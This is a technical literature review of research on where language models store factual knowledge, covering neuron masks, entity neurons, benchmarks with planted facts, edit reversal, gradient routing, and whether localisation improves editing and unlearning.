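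Other experiments have found separate sets of units that affect the same answer in a single format. Yavuz studied two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. The answer is Scar, and the intermediate answer is Simba. For each question, he selected twelve neurons and set them to the activations they had on the first step alone. This made the model prefer the intermediate answer in 28 of 32 cases across three small models, while doing the same to twelve random neurons never did.

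Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of the twelve neurons. In 17 of the 28 cases, two subsets with no neuron in common could each change the preferred answer. This happened in 13 of the 15 cases where the model was unsure, meaning the correct answer had a small lead, but in only 4 of the 13 where the lead was large. He chose the dividing line between small and large leads after seeing some of the data. Elhelo and colleagues used well-known facts, so such alternative subsets may be rarer in their experiments.

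In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) went further by penalising overlap with an earlier search. They masked connections between the heads and MLPs of GPT-2 on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". Two sets of 1,158 and 1,289 connections each performed the task perfectly with all other connections switched off. The two sets shared 96 connections, compared with about 46 expected by chance. Two masks can therefore perform the same task with little overlap.

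Elhelo and colleagues have another argument for separate storage, based on what the deletions damage. Their masks did not remove a fact from every format, as deleting a single shared store should. The masks also did not damage every fact in a format, as they should if each format had its own mechanism for reading a shared store and the masks had deleted that mechanism.

But a search can also exploit small differences in how much the same neurons contribute in each question format. Suppose four neurons all support the correct answer. In an open question they add 3, 3, 1 and 1 to its score, and in multiple choice they add 1, 1, 3 and 3. A wrong answer scores 5 in both formats.

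| | Open question | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| All four neurons active | 8 | 8 |
| First two deleted | 2 | 6 |
| Last two deleted | 6 | 2 |

Deleting the first two neurons makes the model fail only the open question, and deleting the last two makes it fail only multiple choice. Patching gives the same separation, with the first two neurons alone producing scores of 6 and 2. Each pair is therefore necessary and sufficient for only one format, even though all four neurons contribute to both. The results of Elhelo and colleagues rule out a store that every format uses identically, but not a shared store whose parts matter more in some formats than in others.

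### Neurons that respond to one entity

There is also direct evidence that models use some neurons across many questions. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) looked for hidden MLP neurons that respond to a single person, place or other entity, whatever the question, in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. The title refers to the "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to one particular person.

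They used 200 popular entities and prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". For each neuron, they recorded the activation at the last token of the name and standardised it using 399 general prompts. They then ranked the neurons by

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z},$$

where $z$ is the standardised activation. A neuron with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 50, while one with the same mean and a standard deviation of 5 scores 20. The formula therefore favours neurons that respond both strongly and consistently. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron was in one of the first six of 28 layers for 99% of the entities.

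To test whether the model relies on these neurons, Yona and colleagues multiplied their activations by factors down to −3. At −3, a score for recalling facts about Barack Obama fell from 1.0 to 0.123, while the score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed their test for this selective effect. This intervention is stronger than deletion because it reverses the neuron's effect. The results therefore do not show that setting the neuron to zero would remove the facts.

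They also tested whether a neuron could restore the facts when the name was missing. They replaced the name with "X", gave the model an average internal vector for entities at that position, and then activated the entity's own neuron. The correct answer was among the model's top five tokens for 63.3% of the 109 questions that it could answer with the name present. The rate was 1.8% with the average vector alone, and the same when they activated another entity's neuron.

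Yona and colleagues chose the best of nine activation strengths for each entity, which inflates the result. But if each strength had a 1.8% chance of success, at least one of the nine would succeed at most 16% of the time, so this choice cannot explain the whole effect. Activating several neurons instead of one helped with only one more entity.

The same neuron usually ranked first when the researchers misspelled Obama's name or wrote "Paris" in other scripts, and further training to follow instructions left the top neuron unchanged for 190 of the 200 entities. But some neurons are less specific than the name "entity cell" suggests. Madrid shares its neuron with the football club Atlético de Madrid, Japan with the Empire of Japan, and Troy with Helen of Troy. The names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers measured the activation at that word. Names with the same last word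 don't always share a neuron, though, since Mexico and New Mexico have different ones.

The effects were much weaker in models from other developers.

| Model | Neurons with a selective effect, of 200 | Of these, neurons that restored facts |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |

In OLMo-7B, reversing the neuron also lowered recall for the comparison entity.

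These neurons may identify the entity so that later layers can retrieve facts about it, rather than store the facts themselves. Even so, they could be a shared part that the masks of Elhelo and colleagues would miss. Deleting a neuron that identifies France should damage the fact about its capital in every format, so the specificity loss penalizes selecting it.

A search for the shared part would have to reward masks that suppress the fact in every format at once and leave other facts intact. A mask much smaller than the format-specific masks combined would be evidence that the formats rely on a common part. If the search needed about as many neurons as all the separate masks together, the case for separate storage would be stronger. Qwen2.5-7B would suit this test because its entity neurons have the clearest effects.

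## Tests in which the location of the knowledge is known

A deletion experiment cannot show whether a mask found where a model stores a fact, because the true location is unknown. Researchers can instead choose the location themselves, as Lee and colleagues did when they froze all of a model except a random 10% of its value vectors and trained it on new facts. They can then check whether a localisation method finds the chosen weights. Recalling the new facts will usually also require some of the frozen weights, such as those that help the model process the question. A method scores lower if it also selects these necessary weights.

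### Planting a sentence in chosen neurons

Chang, Thomason and Jia (2023), in *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?*, built the first benchmark of this kind. They used 156 sentences defining things that became well known in 2021, such as the Gamma variant of the coronavirus, too recent to be in the models' training data. For each sentence, they started from the original model, chose value vectors at random from the MLP layers, and trained only these until the average loss fell below 0.05, which corresponds to a probability of about 95% for each token. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 hidden MLP neurons, so planting a sentence in 0.1% of them means changing the outgoing weights of about 307.

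They then tested five ways of finding the planted neurons. Zero-Out deletes one neuron at a time and measures how much the loss on the sentence rises. Activations multiplies the size of a neuron's activation by the length of its value vector. Integrated gradients is the method Dai and colleagues used to find knowledge neurons. Slimming and Hard Concrete learn a mask over all the neurons together while the weights stay frozen.

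Both mask methods look for a small set of neurons that lets the model recite the sentence, so they resemble the expression objective of Bayazit and colleagues more than their suppression objective. Slimming allows mask values anywhere between 0 and 1. Hard Concrete pushes them towards the two ends by adding random noise during training:

$$\hat m_i = \sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{u_i}{1-u_i} + \ln m_i\right)\right)$$

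Here $m_i$ is the trainable number for neuron $i$, $u_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is a temperature. The noise has the same distribution as in the GPT-2 search.

The table shows each method's recall, the percentage of planted neurons it found when it selected as many neurons as the researchers had planted (0.1%).

| Method | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Pythia 2.8B | Pythia 6.9B |
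|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 56.4 | 47.5 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| Slimming | 58.9 | 35.4 | 48.3 | 48.5 |
| Zero-Out | 54.1 | 14.3 | 16.5 | not run |
| Integrated gradients | 53.5 | 13.8 | 18.0 | 29.3 |
| Activations | 11.1 | 7.5 | 21.6 | 34.0 |
| Random neurons | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

These tests give the most direct evidence that learned masks can find where a model has stored something. Hard Concrete did about 500 times as well as chance, and in the three larger models both mask methods clearly beat the methods that score neurons one at a time. Chang and colleagues suggest that masks do better because they account for how neurons work together.

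But about half of the neurons that Hard Concrete selected were wrong. When it could select five times as many neurons as were planted, it found 68% to 94% of the planted ones, but at least four fifths of a selection that size must be wrong. Recall was also lower, at 30% to 50% with a selection of equal size, when the researchers spread each sentence over 1% of the neurons.

Some of these errors may be less serious than they appear. Training may have left some of the chosen neurons with little effect, so missing them would not matter. Some of the wrongly selected neurons may be ones the model needs to recite any English sentence, and a mask trained to express the sentence should keep those.

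### Deleting passages the model memorised by itself

Chang and colleagues ran the same five methods on passages that the models had memorised during ordinary training, including poems, software licences and postal addresses. They had 505 passages for each Pythia model and 105 for GPT-2 XL. The true location of each passage in the weights is unknown, so they deleted the selected neurons and measured how many tokens of the passage the model still predicted correctly. The other memorised passages served as controls. The table gives the change in accuracy for Pythia 6.9B, in percentage points.

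| Method | Neurons deleted | Target passage | Other memorised passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Concrete | 0.1% | −29.2 | −3.8 |
| | 0.5% | −57.7 | −14.7 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.1% | −16.9 | −2.3 |
| | 0.5% | −32.3 | −4.9 |
| Random neurons | 0.5% | −0.2 | −0.2 |

Hard Concrete suppressed the target most strongly but also did the most damage to other passages. It is fairer to compare deletions that had similar effects on the target. In Pythia 6.9B, Hard Concrete at 0.1% did slightly less damage to other passages than integrated gradients at 0.5%. In Pythia 2.8B, integrated gradients at 0.5% did little more than half as much damage as Hard Concrete at 0.1%. The learned mask is therefore better at finding neurons that matter for the target, but not consistently better at avoiding those that also matter for other passages.

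In GPT-2 XL, deleting the neurons for one address also harmed recall of other addresses, and the same happened among poems, Shakespeare and the Bible. Chang and colleagues leave open whether the method is imprecise or the model uses the same neurons for related passages, in which case no neuron mask could separate them.

The two tests ranked the methods in the same order, which is some evidence that success with planted sentences carries over to ordinary memorisation. However, both tests use text that a model repeats almost word for word, which Chang and colleagues distinguish from knowing a fact that can appear in many wordings. Both tests were also limited to MLP neurons. *Guess or Recall?* (2025) studies attention in the same Pythia family, but locates memorisation only indirectly, by analysing classifiers trained on the attention weights.

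### Planting personal data in individual weights

In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) took two open models, OLMo-2 1B and OLMo-3 7B, and planted facts in individual weights rather than whole neurons. They used these facts to test unlearning, the removal of chosen information from a trained model. The facts were email addresses, birth cities, phone numbers and other details of 1,200 invented people.

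The researchers divided the people into six groups and assigned each group a random 5% of the eligible weights, with no overlap between groups. The embeddings, the normalisation parameters and the last two layers were not eligible. When a training text was about someone in a group, they computed the gradients as usual but set them to zero outside that group's weights. Three groups later formed the set to forget and the other three the set to retain, so the information to forget was in 15% of the eligible weights.

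Training only on invented profiles could have damaged the models' other abilities. Boglioni and colleagues therefore mixed the 3.4 billion tokens of profiles and questions with 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary pretraining text, which could update every weight. Scores on four general benchmarks changed little. The largest change was about four points on one science test for the 7B model, and its score on a harder version of that test changed in the opposite direction. Chang and colleagues trained each model on a single sentence until the model could recite it, without this safeguard.

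When the models could change only 1% or 2% of the weights per group, they memorised too little to be useful. Even with 5%, they memorised less than models that could change all their weights. The researchers kept only facts that the models gave correctly when asked.

### Whether unlearning changes the planted weights

To measure precision, Boglioni and colleagues compared each weight before and after unlearning. They used the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen planted weight gets a higher score than a randomly chosen other weight. Suppose the score is the size of the change, and two planted weights changed by 5 and 2 while two others changed by 3 and 1. The planted weight changed more in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. A method that ignores the location gets an AUC of 0.5. They also tried other scores, such as whether the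 change reversed what the planting had done, and reported whichever gave the method its best result.

They tested three existing methods and a fourth, OracleGrad. AlphaEdit rewrites the second MLP matrices of a few layers and is designed to leave other facts unchanged. MemFlex uses gradients to pick the modules in which the information to forget and the information to retain differ most. SimNPO trains the model to make the unwanted answers less likely. OracleGrad is given the locations of the planted weights and changes only those weights, raising the loss on the facts to forget and lowering it on the facts to retain. The table shows the results for email addresses in the 1B model.

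| Method | Correct tokens, facts to forget | Correct tokens, facts to retain | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEdit | 63.2% | 58.8% | 0.500 |
| MemFlex | 36.8% | 98.0% | 0.500 |
| SimNPO | 17.7% | 100% | 0.515 |
| OracleGrad | 1.6% | 100% | 0.915 |

The AUC hardly varied between the four kinds of personal data or between the two models. SimNPO suppressed most of the answers, but its AUC never exceeded 0.516. A model can therefore stop giving a fact after changes that are spread almost evenly over the weights that store it and the weights that do not. In deletion experiments too, suppressing a fact is weak evidence that the intervention reached the weights where training stored it.

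OracleGrad's AUC is below 1 even though it can change only the planted weights. If each weight's score was the size of its change, an AUC of 0.915 would mean that about 17% of the planted weights did not change.

Confining the updates to the planted weights also made the forgetting last longer. The researchers trained each model further on other people's personal data and then prompted it up to 200 times for the forgotten details. For email addresses, OracleGrad leaked the fewest profiles, SimNPO somewhat more, and the other two methods a large share. For phone and driver's licence numbers, SimNPO did as well as OracleGrad. In the 7B model, however, SimNPO lowered scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by 25 to 31 points, while OracleGrad lowered them by at most 1.5.

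Boglioni and colleagues conclude that precise targeting leads to more robust unlearning. Their comparison does not isolate the effect of location, because OracleGrad also has a different training objective from SimNPO and changes far fewer weights. It lacks a control that uses OracleGrad with a random 15% of the weights. This control would be useful because a random region did about as well as the true one in the unlearning experiments of Lee and colleagues.

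The test of specificity is also easier than the one used on GPT-2. The facts to forget are always of a different kind from the facts to retain (email addresses and licence numbers, for example), because some methods did badly when both were of the same kind. A method could therefore do well by suppressing email addresses in general. Bayazit and colleagues used control facts with the same relation as the target facts, which rules out this shortcut.

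### Why the planted unit matters

In the benchmark of Chang and colleagues, a method that selects neurons can get a perfect score because the researchers planted each sentence in complete value vectors. Such a method can't get a perfect score in LACUNA, where the planted weights are scattered at random. A neuron with 2,000 outgoing weights contains about 300 weights to forget, and so does every other neuron of that size. Choosing one neuron over another therefore doesn't improve the score, and even a perfect neuron mask would score about 0.5.

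The same applies to methods that choose layers or modules, so AlphaEdit and MemFlex were almost bound to score low. Boglioni and colleagues also measured precision within the modules that these methods had changed, and found it no better. But the low scores do not show that the methods would miss knowledge that follows the model's structure, as the key-value reading of MLP layers suggests ordinary knowledge might. In early trials, they planted the data in random attention heads and neurons instead, and the models memorised it about equally well. They chose single weights because this requires no assumptions about the architecture. A second release with planted neurons would allow a fair test of neuron methods.

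Masks over individual weights could score well on LACUNA, but Boglioni and colleagues did not test any learned mask. Such a test would be simple to interpret, because about 15% of the weights in a random mask would be among those that hold the knowledge to be forgotten. A trained mask with 60% of its weights there would have found the right area, and one with 16% would not. The test would also help explain why repeated searches in GPT-2 found such different weights. Two masks that each select 1% of the model's weights could have almost none in common and still both lie within the 15% where the knowledge was planted.

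### One mask that reverses many edits

Editing methods also write information in a known place. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced together with causal tracing, gives a model a new answer by changing the second MLP matrix of one layer. MEMIT does this for many facts at once, over several layers. Holmov and colleagues made thousands of such edits, including one that makes the model answer "krypton" instead of "radium" when asked what Marie Curie discovered. They then trained a single mask over the weights of the edited matrix to restore the original answers.

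For ROME, each of the 3,000 training edits had its own version of the matrix, and all versions shared one mask. The loss trained the mask to make the original answer more likely than the new one, keep the model's predictions close to those of the unedited model, and remove no more than about 10% of the weights. The table shows how often the original answer became more likely than the new one, including on edits not used to train the mask.

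| Editing method | Model | Weights removed from the matrix | Training edits reversed | Test edits reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | GPT-2 XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% |
| | Llama-3.2 3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% |
| MEMIT | GPT-2 XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% |
| | Llama-3.2 3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% |
| | Qwen2.5 7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% |

Before the mask was applied, the original answer was the more likely one in at most 7.2% of cases. The mask for ROME edits also reversed 77% of edits in GPT-2 XL and 59% in Llama on ten relations absent from its training data.

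The same mask reverses edits about chemists, cities and languages, so it cannot have located any one of those facts. Holmov and colleagues argue that it removes something all the edits share. In GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit makes the edited layer's contribution to the new answer 35 times as large as normal. Attention in later layers then focuses too heavily on this signal, which overrides the original answer. The mask removes this excess attention. When the researchers applied the mask while making new edits, ROME's success rate fell from 98% to 38%. They conclude that these edits suppress the original fact without erasing it.

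The location is known only to the level of the matrix, and the search was limited to that matrix, so this test does not show whether a mask can find the right part of a model. It does show that a mask need not select the weights that training or editing changed most. Only 18% of the selected weights in GPT-2 XL had received large updates. Holmov and colleagues also report that the average update at the selected positions was ten times smaller than in the matrix as a whole, but the ratio of the two averages for GPT-2 XL is almost exactly the share of weights that the mask removed. They may have averaged over the whole matrix, counting every unselected position as zero, in which case the selected weights changed by a typical amount.

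There was no comparison with random masks of the same size, but simple pruning rules provide a partial substitute. To reverse 90% of edits, a rule that removed the weights the edit had changed most had to remove 30% of the matrix, and rules that removed whole neurons had to remove 90% or more of it. Removing individual weights again worked better than removing whole neurons, although nobody trained a neuron mask for this task.

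### Reserving weights for a subject during training

Developers can also decide before training where a model will store knowledge. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) did this with selective gradient masking. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and, in every layer, reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero.

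The training rule depends on what the developers know about each text.

| Text | Reserved weights | All other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled as biology | Learn from it | Stay fixed |
| Labelled as another subject | Switched off | Learn from it |
| No label | Learn from it | Learn from it |

Under the rule in the second row, the rest of the model learns to work without the reserved part. LACUNA has no such rule. Ordinary text trains its planted weights along with all the others, so setting them to zero would probably damage much more than the planted facts.

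Shilov and colleagues compared models that were equally good at other subjects and found that deleting the reserved weights removed more biology knowledge than leaving biology articles out of the training data. Filtering by article leaves in the biology that appears in articles on other subjects. The reserved-weight method took about 5% more computation. To test whether the knowledge was gone, they retrained the models on biology. The model with deleted weights needed 92 million tokens of biology to catch up with an ordinary model, while a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method for finished models, needed 13 million.

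A smaller experiment measured how much knowledge ended up outside the reserved weights. The researchers trained models on children's stories in English and Spanish, reserved weights for Spanish, and left some of the Spanish text unlabelled. In one run, the model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the researchers deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on about 965,000 Spanish tokens, so less than 1% of the information had leaked into the other weights. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

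The reason seems to be that once the reserved weights had begun to specialise in Spanish, unlabelled Spanish text mainly changed those weights too. This suggests that a model can keep adding knowledge of a subject to the weights that already handle it. It does not show that ordinary training makes weights specialise in this way, because here the labelled text had started the specialisation.

These models are tiny by current standards, and Shilov and colleagues measured only the loss on biology and Spanish text, not whether the models could answer questions. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) has since applied the approach to models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. It froze the pretrained models and directed the new learning into small added modules, so it does not test whether pretraining can confine knowledge at that scale.

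### Whether planted knowledge resembles ordinary knowledge

In ordinary pretraining, every text can change every weight, and training on later texts can overwrite what the model learned from earlier ones. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) reviews evidence that models tend to forget examples from early in training unless they see them again, and that they memorise repeated text far more often. Planted facts, by contrast, come late in training and in large quantities. LACUNA used 3.4 billion tokens on 1,200 invented people, or nearly three million tokens per person. Few real people outside public life are likely to have that much text about them in a training corpus.

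This repetition could make planted facts easier to find than ordinary ones. Confining training to a few weights may also mean that each has to change more than if the training were spread over many. Chang and colleagues' results fit this, since every method had higher recall when they planted a sentence in fewer neurons. ROME edits are an extreme case. Holmov and colleagues found that in GPT-2 XL, edited answers had an average probability of 87%, compared with only 4.5% for the original answers before editing.

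In another respect, planting makes the task harder, because the weights are chosen at random, without regard to the model's existing structure. Ordinary training may place a fact near related ones or in neurons that already respond to its subject, and a method that exploits this structure could work better on ordinary knowledge than on LACUNA. So a method's score on planted knowledge is not a simple upper or lower limit on how well it locates what a model learned in pretraining.

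Knowledge that a model already has also doesn't move into a reserved part of the model just because later training is directed there. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) tried to move hazardous biology knowledge in a pretrained mixture-of-experts model into removable experts. Masking the gradients stopped the original experts from learning from new biology text but didn't remove what they already knew. Two further mechanisms moved some of this knowledge out of them. After the researchers took out the removable experts, the model still scored 64.3% on a test of hazardous biology, and they needed a separate clean-up step to target the remaining knowledge.

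Researchers could make planted facts more like ordinary ones by planting them earlier and repeating them less often. They could confine the updates for facts about a few hundred invented people to chosen weights at different points in pretraining, show the model each fact tens of times instead of thousands, and then continue with ordinary text. If learned masks still found the planted weights, their results on ordinary facts would be easier to trust. Some planted facts would probably not survive the later training. Finding the smallest number of repetitions that works would show how far a model can confine a fact under realistic conditions.

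## Whether knowing the location helps to edit or unlearn

When researchers have tried to edit or unlearn a fact by changing parts of a model other than where the fact was located, the same kind of change has often worked just as well. Many editing and unlearning methods locate the fact first, then change only that part of the model and freeze the rest. They assume that if certain weights store a fact, a change made elsewhere should need to be larger or do more harm to other knowledge, because it would have to work around the stored fact.

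### Editing at layers that causal tracing did not pick

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, gave the first strong evidence against the inference. They took 652 facts from a collection called CounterFact, all of which GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers, completes correctly. For each fact, they used causal tracing to estimate how much information about the answer the MLPs carry at each layer. They then used ROME to write a false answer into one layer at a time, trying nine layers, and scored each edit by how far it raised the probability $p$ of the false answer:

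$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

An edit that raises the probability from 0.02 to 0.90 scores 0.88/0.98, or about 0.90.

Facts with a larger tracing effect at a layer were generally no easier to rewrite there, which suggests that tracing doesn't show where to edit. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6% of the variance in rewrite scores. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

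The 94.7% is less impressive than it looks because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer except the last, so most of the variance presumably comes from the gap between the last layer and the others. When nearly every edit succeeds, there is little variation for tracing results to predict. It is more informative that ROME works at almost every layer. For many facts, the tracing effect peaked in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, but edits within that range still worked.

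Hase and colleagues also tested four editing methods on tasks that leave more room for failure, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. The choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance in editing success on average, and the causal tracing results explained at most 3.2 percentage points more. The largest gain came on a task with little practical use, in which they trained the model to give the right answer despite the same noise that causal tracing adds to the subject. Further tests with GPT-2 XL and with a second set of facts supported the main result.

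Their explanation is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Every layer adds to the same running vector, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. Causal tracing may still correctly identify where the model carries the information, but that need not be the best place to change it. These experiments compare whole layers, so they don't show whether it would be better to edit a smaller, more precisely located part.

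### Unlearning in random value vectors

Lee and colleagues tested smaller parts of the model, the value vectors in the MLPs. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and OLMo-2-7B-Instruct on all of TOFU, a set of 4,000 questions and answers about invented authors. They then tried to make the models forget 10% of the answers and keep the rest, while changing only 10% of the value vectors. They chose these vectors with one of three localisation methods or, as a control, at random. Two of the methods, Activations and MemFlex, had also been used in the tests with planted knowledge. The third, WAGLE, uses gradients to favour weights that matter for the facts to forget and penalises those that also matter for the facts to keep.

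A method can always make a model forget more by damaging it more, so the researchers measured the trade-off between forgetting and retention. They blended the weights of the original and unlearned models in 21 proportions, plotted forgetting against retention, and took the area under the curve. They measured both using extraction strength, the share of an answer that the model can finish by itself. If an answer has 20 tokens and the model needs the first five before it completes the rest correctly, the strength is 0.75. They also recorded TOFU's own measure of forgetting, a statistical comparison with a model that never saw the facts, at the point where general usefulness had fallen to 95% of its original level. Higher is better for both the area and TOFU's measure.

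| Vectors chosen by | Llama: area | Llama: forget quality | OLMo: area | OLMo: forget quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0.529 | −14.87 | 0.582 | −14.13 |
| Activations | 0.522 | −16.84 | 0.542 | −14.44 |
| WAGLE | 0.525 | −16.61 | 0.517 | −15.17 |
| MemFlex | 0.491 | −15.97 | 0.508 | −16.53 |

Random vectors came out best in every column, but some of the margins are tiny. For Llama, the area for random vectors is 0.004 better than WAGLE's, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.005 across the three random draws. The safer conclusion is therefore that the localisation methods did not help, rather than that random choice is better.

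In three follow-up tests with Llama, WAGLE's area was at most slightly larger than that of a random choice, and its forget quality was always worse. One of these tests applied WAGLE to individual weights, as its designers intended, but allowed changes to 80% of them. A random 80% would include about 80% of the weights WAGLE selected, so this test was unlikely to detect an effect of location.

A later comparison found much the same with a far smaller region. In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) unlearned facts derived from TOFU in Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B by changing about six million weights, roughly 0.3% of the value vectors in the Llama model. Choosing vectors at random worked better than seven of nine other selection rules, including WAGLE and MemFlex, with both unlearning objectives they tried. One of the seven rules aimed to pick the vectors that store the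 facts.

### Unlearning in the planted region

These methods may have failed because they choose the wrong vectors, which is plausible because Boglioni and colleagues found that MemFlex changed planted weights no more than others. Lee and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment with planted facts, whose location they already knew. They first trained a model only on the answers to keep, then planted the answers to forget in a random 10% of its value vectors. They then unlearned those answers, either in the same vectors or in another random 10% that did not overlap.

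They did this with five random seeds and four objectives. WGA directly lowers the probability of the unwanted answers. NPO also lowers it, but less strongly once the model has moved away from its starting point. DPO trains the model to prefer a reply such as "I don't know", and RMU pushes the model's internal vectors in an arbitrary direction. The table gives the area under the trade-off curve.

| Objective | Llama: planted region | Llama: other region | OLMo: planted region | OLMo: other region |
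|---|---|---|---|---|
| WGA | 0.593 | 0.586 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
| NPO | 0.619 | 0.625 | 0.639 | 0.638 |
| DPO | 0.492 | 0.497 | 0.568 | 0.561 |
| RMU | 0.502 | 0.506 | 0.439 | 0.437 |

Across both measures, the planted region did better in nine of the 16 comparisons and the other region in seven. The smallest p-value was 0.31. High p-values do not prove that the two regions are equally good, especially with five seeds, but the average gap in area was never more than 0.018, about the same as the variation between seeds. A further test on invented personal records, such as phone numbers and email addresses, also found no clear difference.

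An unlearning objective based only on the model's answers does not specifically push the planted vectors back to their earlier values. The researchers therefore tried a more direct objective on Llama, training each layer's MLP output to match that of the model never trained on the unwanted answers. The other region could reproduce those outputs about as well as the planted region.

For example, suppose training stored an answer by making neuron A add 4 to the correct word's score, and neuron B is equally active on the same question. Changing B's outgoing weight so that B subtracts 4 cancels this increase as completely as resetting A would. The two edits have different effects only on inputs where A and B have different activations. If a multiple-choice version of the question activates A fully but B at only a quarter of that level, the edit to B leaves 3 of the 4 points. If an unrelated question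 activates B but not A, the edit to B does damage there by lowering the same word's score.

With enough neurons, training can probably find combinations that are active together on the unwanted questions but rarely on others. A random 10% of Llama's value vectors contains about 188 million weights, and the model had to forget only 400 answers. A much smaller region might offer fewer such combinations. Qian and colleagues used a smaller region in their comparison, but they did not confine the facts to known vectors in advance.

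Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they considered only MLPs and that, in their main comparison, they adapted WAGLE and MemFlex to choose whole value vectors, which neither method was designed to do. They also acknowledge that planting facts in a tenth of the vectors is artificial, so the result may not hold for facts that a model learned with all its weights. They chose 10% because the models then learned the facts about as well as with unrestricted training.

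In a separate experiment, Qian and colleagues planted facts in Qwen2.5-7B, either in the model's own weights or in an added LoRA module. Their locator told the two apart almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.981, but unlearning a fact worked better where it had been planted for only 17 of 36 targets. Unlearning through LoRA worked better for 35 of the 36 targets, so if they planted half the facts in each place, the agreement was bound to be close to half. The experiment shows that a part that is easy to train can be the better choice for unlearning wherever the fact is, but location could still matter within one kind of part.

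### Edits to the fact-lookup layers

*Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) gives the best evidence that knowing where a fact is stored can help to edit or unlearn it. The paper divides recall into two steps. In the lookup step, MLPs in fairly early layers add information about a subject, such as an athlete's sport, to the subject's vector. In the extraction step, later attention heads and MLPs turn this information into an answer. Guo and colleagues argue that methods such as causal tracing, which judge a component by its effect on the output, tend to find the extraction step, and that editing there tends to leave the underlying knowledge intact.

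To find the lookup step, they trained probes to read an athlete's sport from the internal vectors after each layer. Probe accuracy rose steeply between layers 2 and 7 in Gemma-7B and between layers 2 and 8 in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, so they treated the MLPs in those layers as the location of this step. They then fine-tuned only these MLPs to give 16 or 64 athletes a false sport. For comparison, they made the same edits in an equal number of parameters chosen by causal tracing, and in the whole model.

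When Guo and colleagues asked about the athletes with the prompt used for training, all the edits worked about equally well. In multiple-choice questions, the models with edited lookup layers chose the new sport over 40 percentage points more often than the others. Guo and colleagues also retrained the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and tested them on the other half. This recovered up to 63% of the supposedly forgotten sports after edits guided by causal tracing, but only about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Probes also showed that the early layers still represented the original sport almost perfectly after the edits guided by causal tracing.

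The advantage over a less informed choice is smaller. In the relearning test, training the whole model, all MLPs or random components was competitive with training the lookup layers. The next table shows the models' remaining accuracy on basketball players after a related test of unlearning every basketball player's sport. Guessing would score 25% on the multiple-choice questions.

| Part trained | Original prompt | Multiple choice |
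|---|---|---|
| Lookup MLPs | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |
| All MLPs | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| Chosen by attribution patching, an approximation of causal tracing | 0.0% | 76.7% |
| Chosen by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
| Random components | 95.2% | 82.2% |

Training the whole model lowers multiple-choice accuracy below chance, so most of the benefit comes from avoiding the components that output-based methods pick. The random components are a poor control here because training them did not even make the models forget the sport on the original prompt. Guo and colleagues used training settings they had tuned for causal tracing, which may not have suited a random selection.

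They also trained masks over individual weights, partly inspired by those of Bayazit and colleagues. When the masks deleted similar numbers of weights, only the one confined to the lookup layers made the model fail the multiple-choice questions about basketball players. On CounterFact, a mask trained over the whole model removed 1.3% of the weights in the attention heads used for extraction, but only 0.1% of the weights in the lookup MLPs. An unrestricted mask therefore seems to disrupt mainly the extraction of knowledge. The GPT-2 masks may have done the same, since they were densest in attention matrices and seemed to suppress the facts much less when the prompts were reworded.

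### Why both results can hold

Lee and colleagues varied which vectors they changed, whereas Guo and colleagues varied which layers. Both regions in the planted experiment were chosen at random from the whole model, so each contained about a tenth of the vectors in any lookup layer. The experiment therefore shows that it hardly matters which vectors training can change if they come from the same mix of layers. It does not test whether changing layers 2 to 8 has different effects from changing layers 20 to 27.

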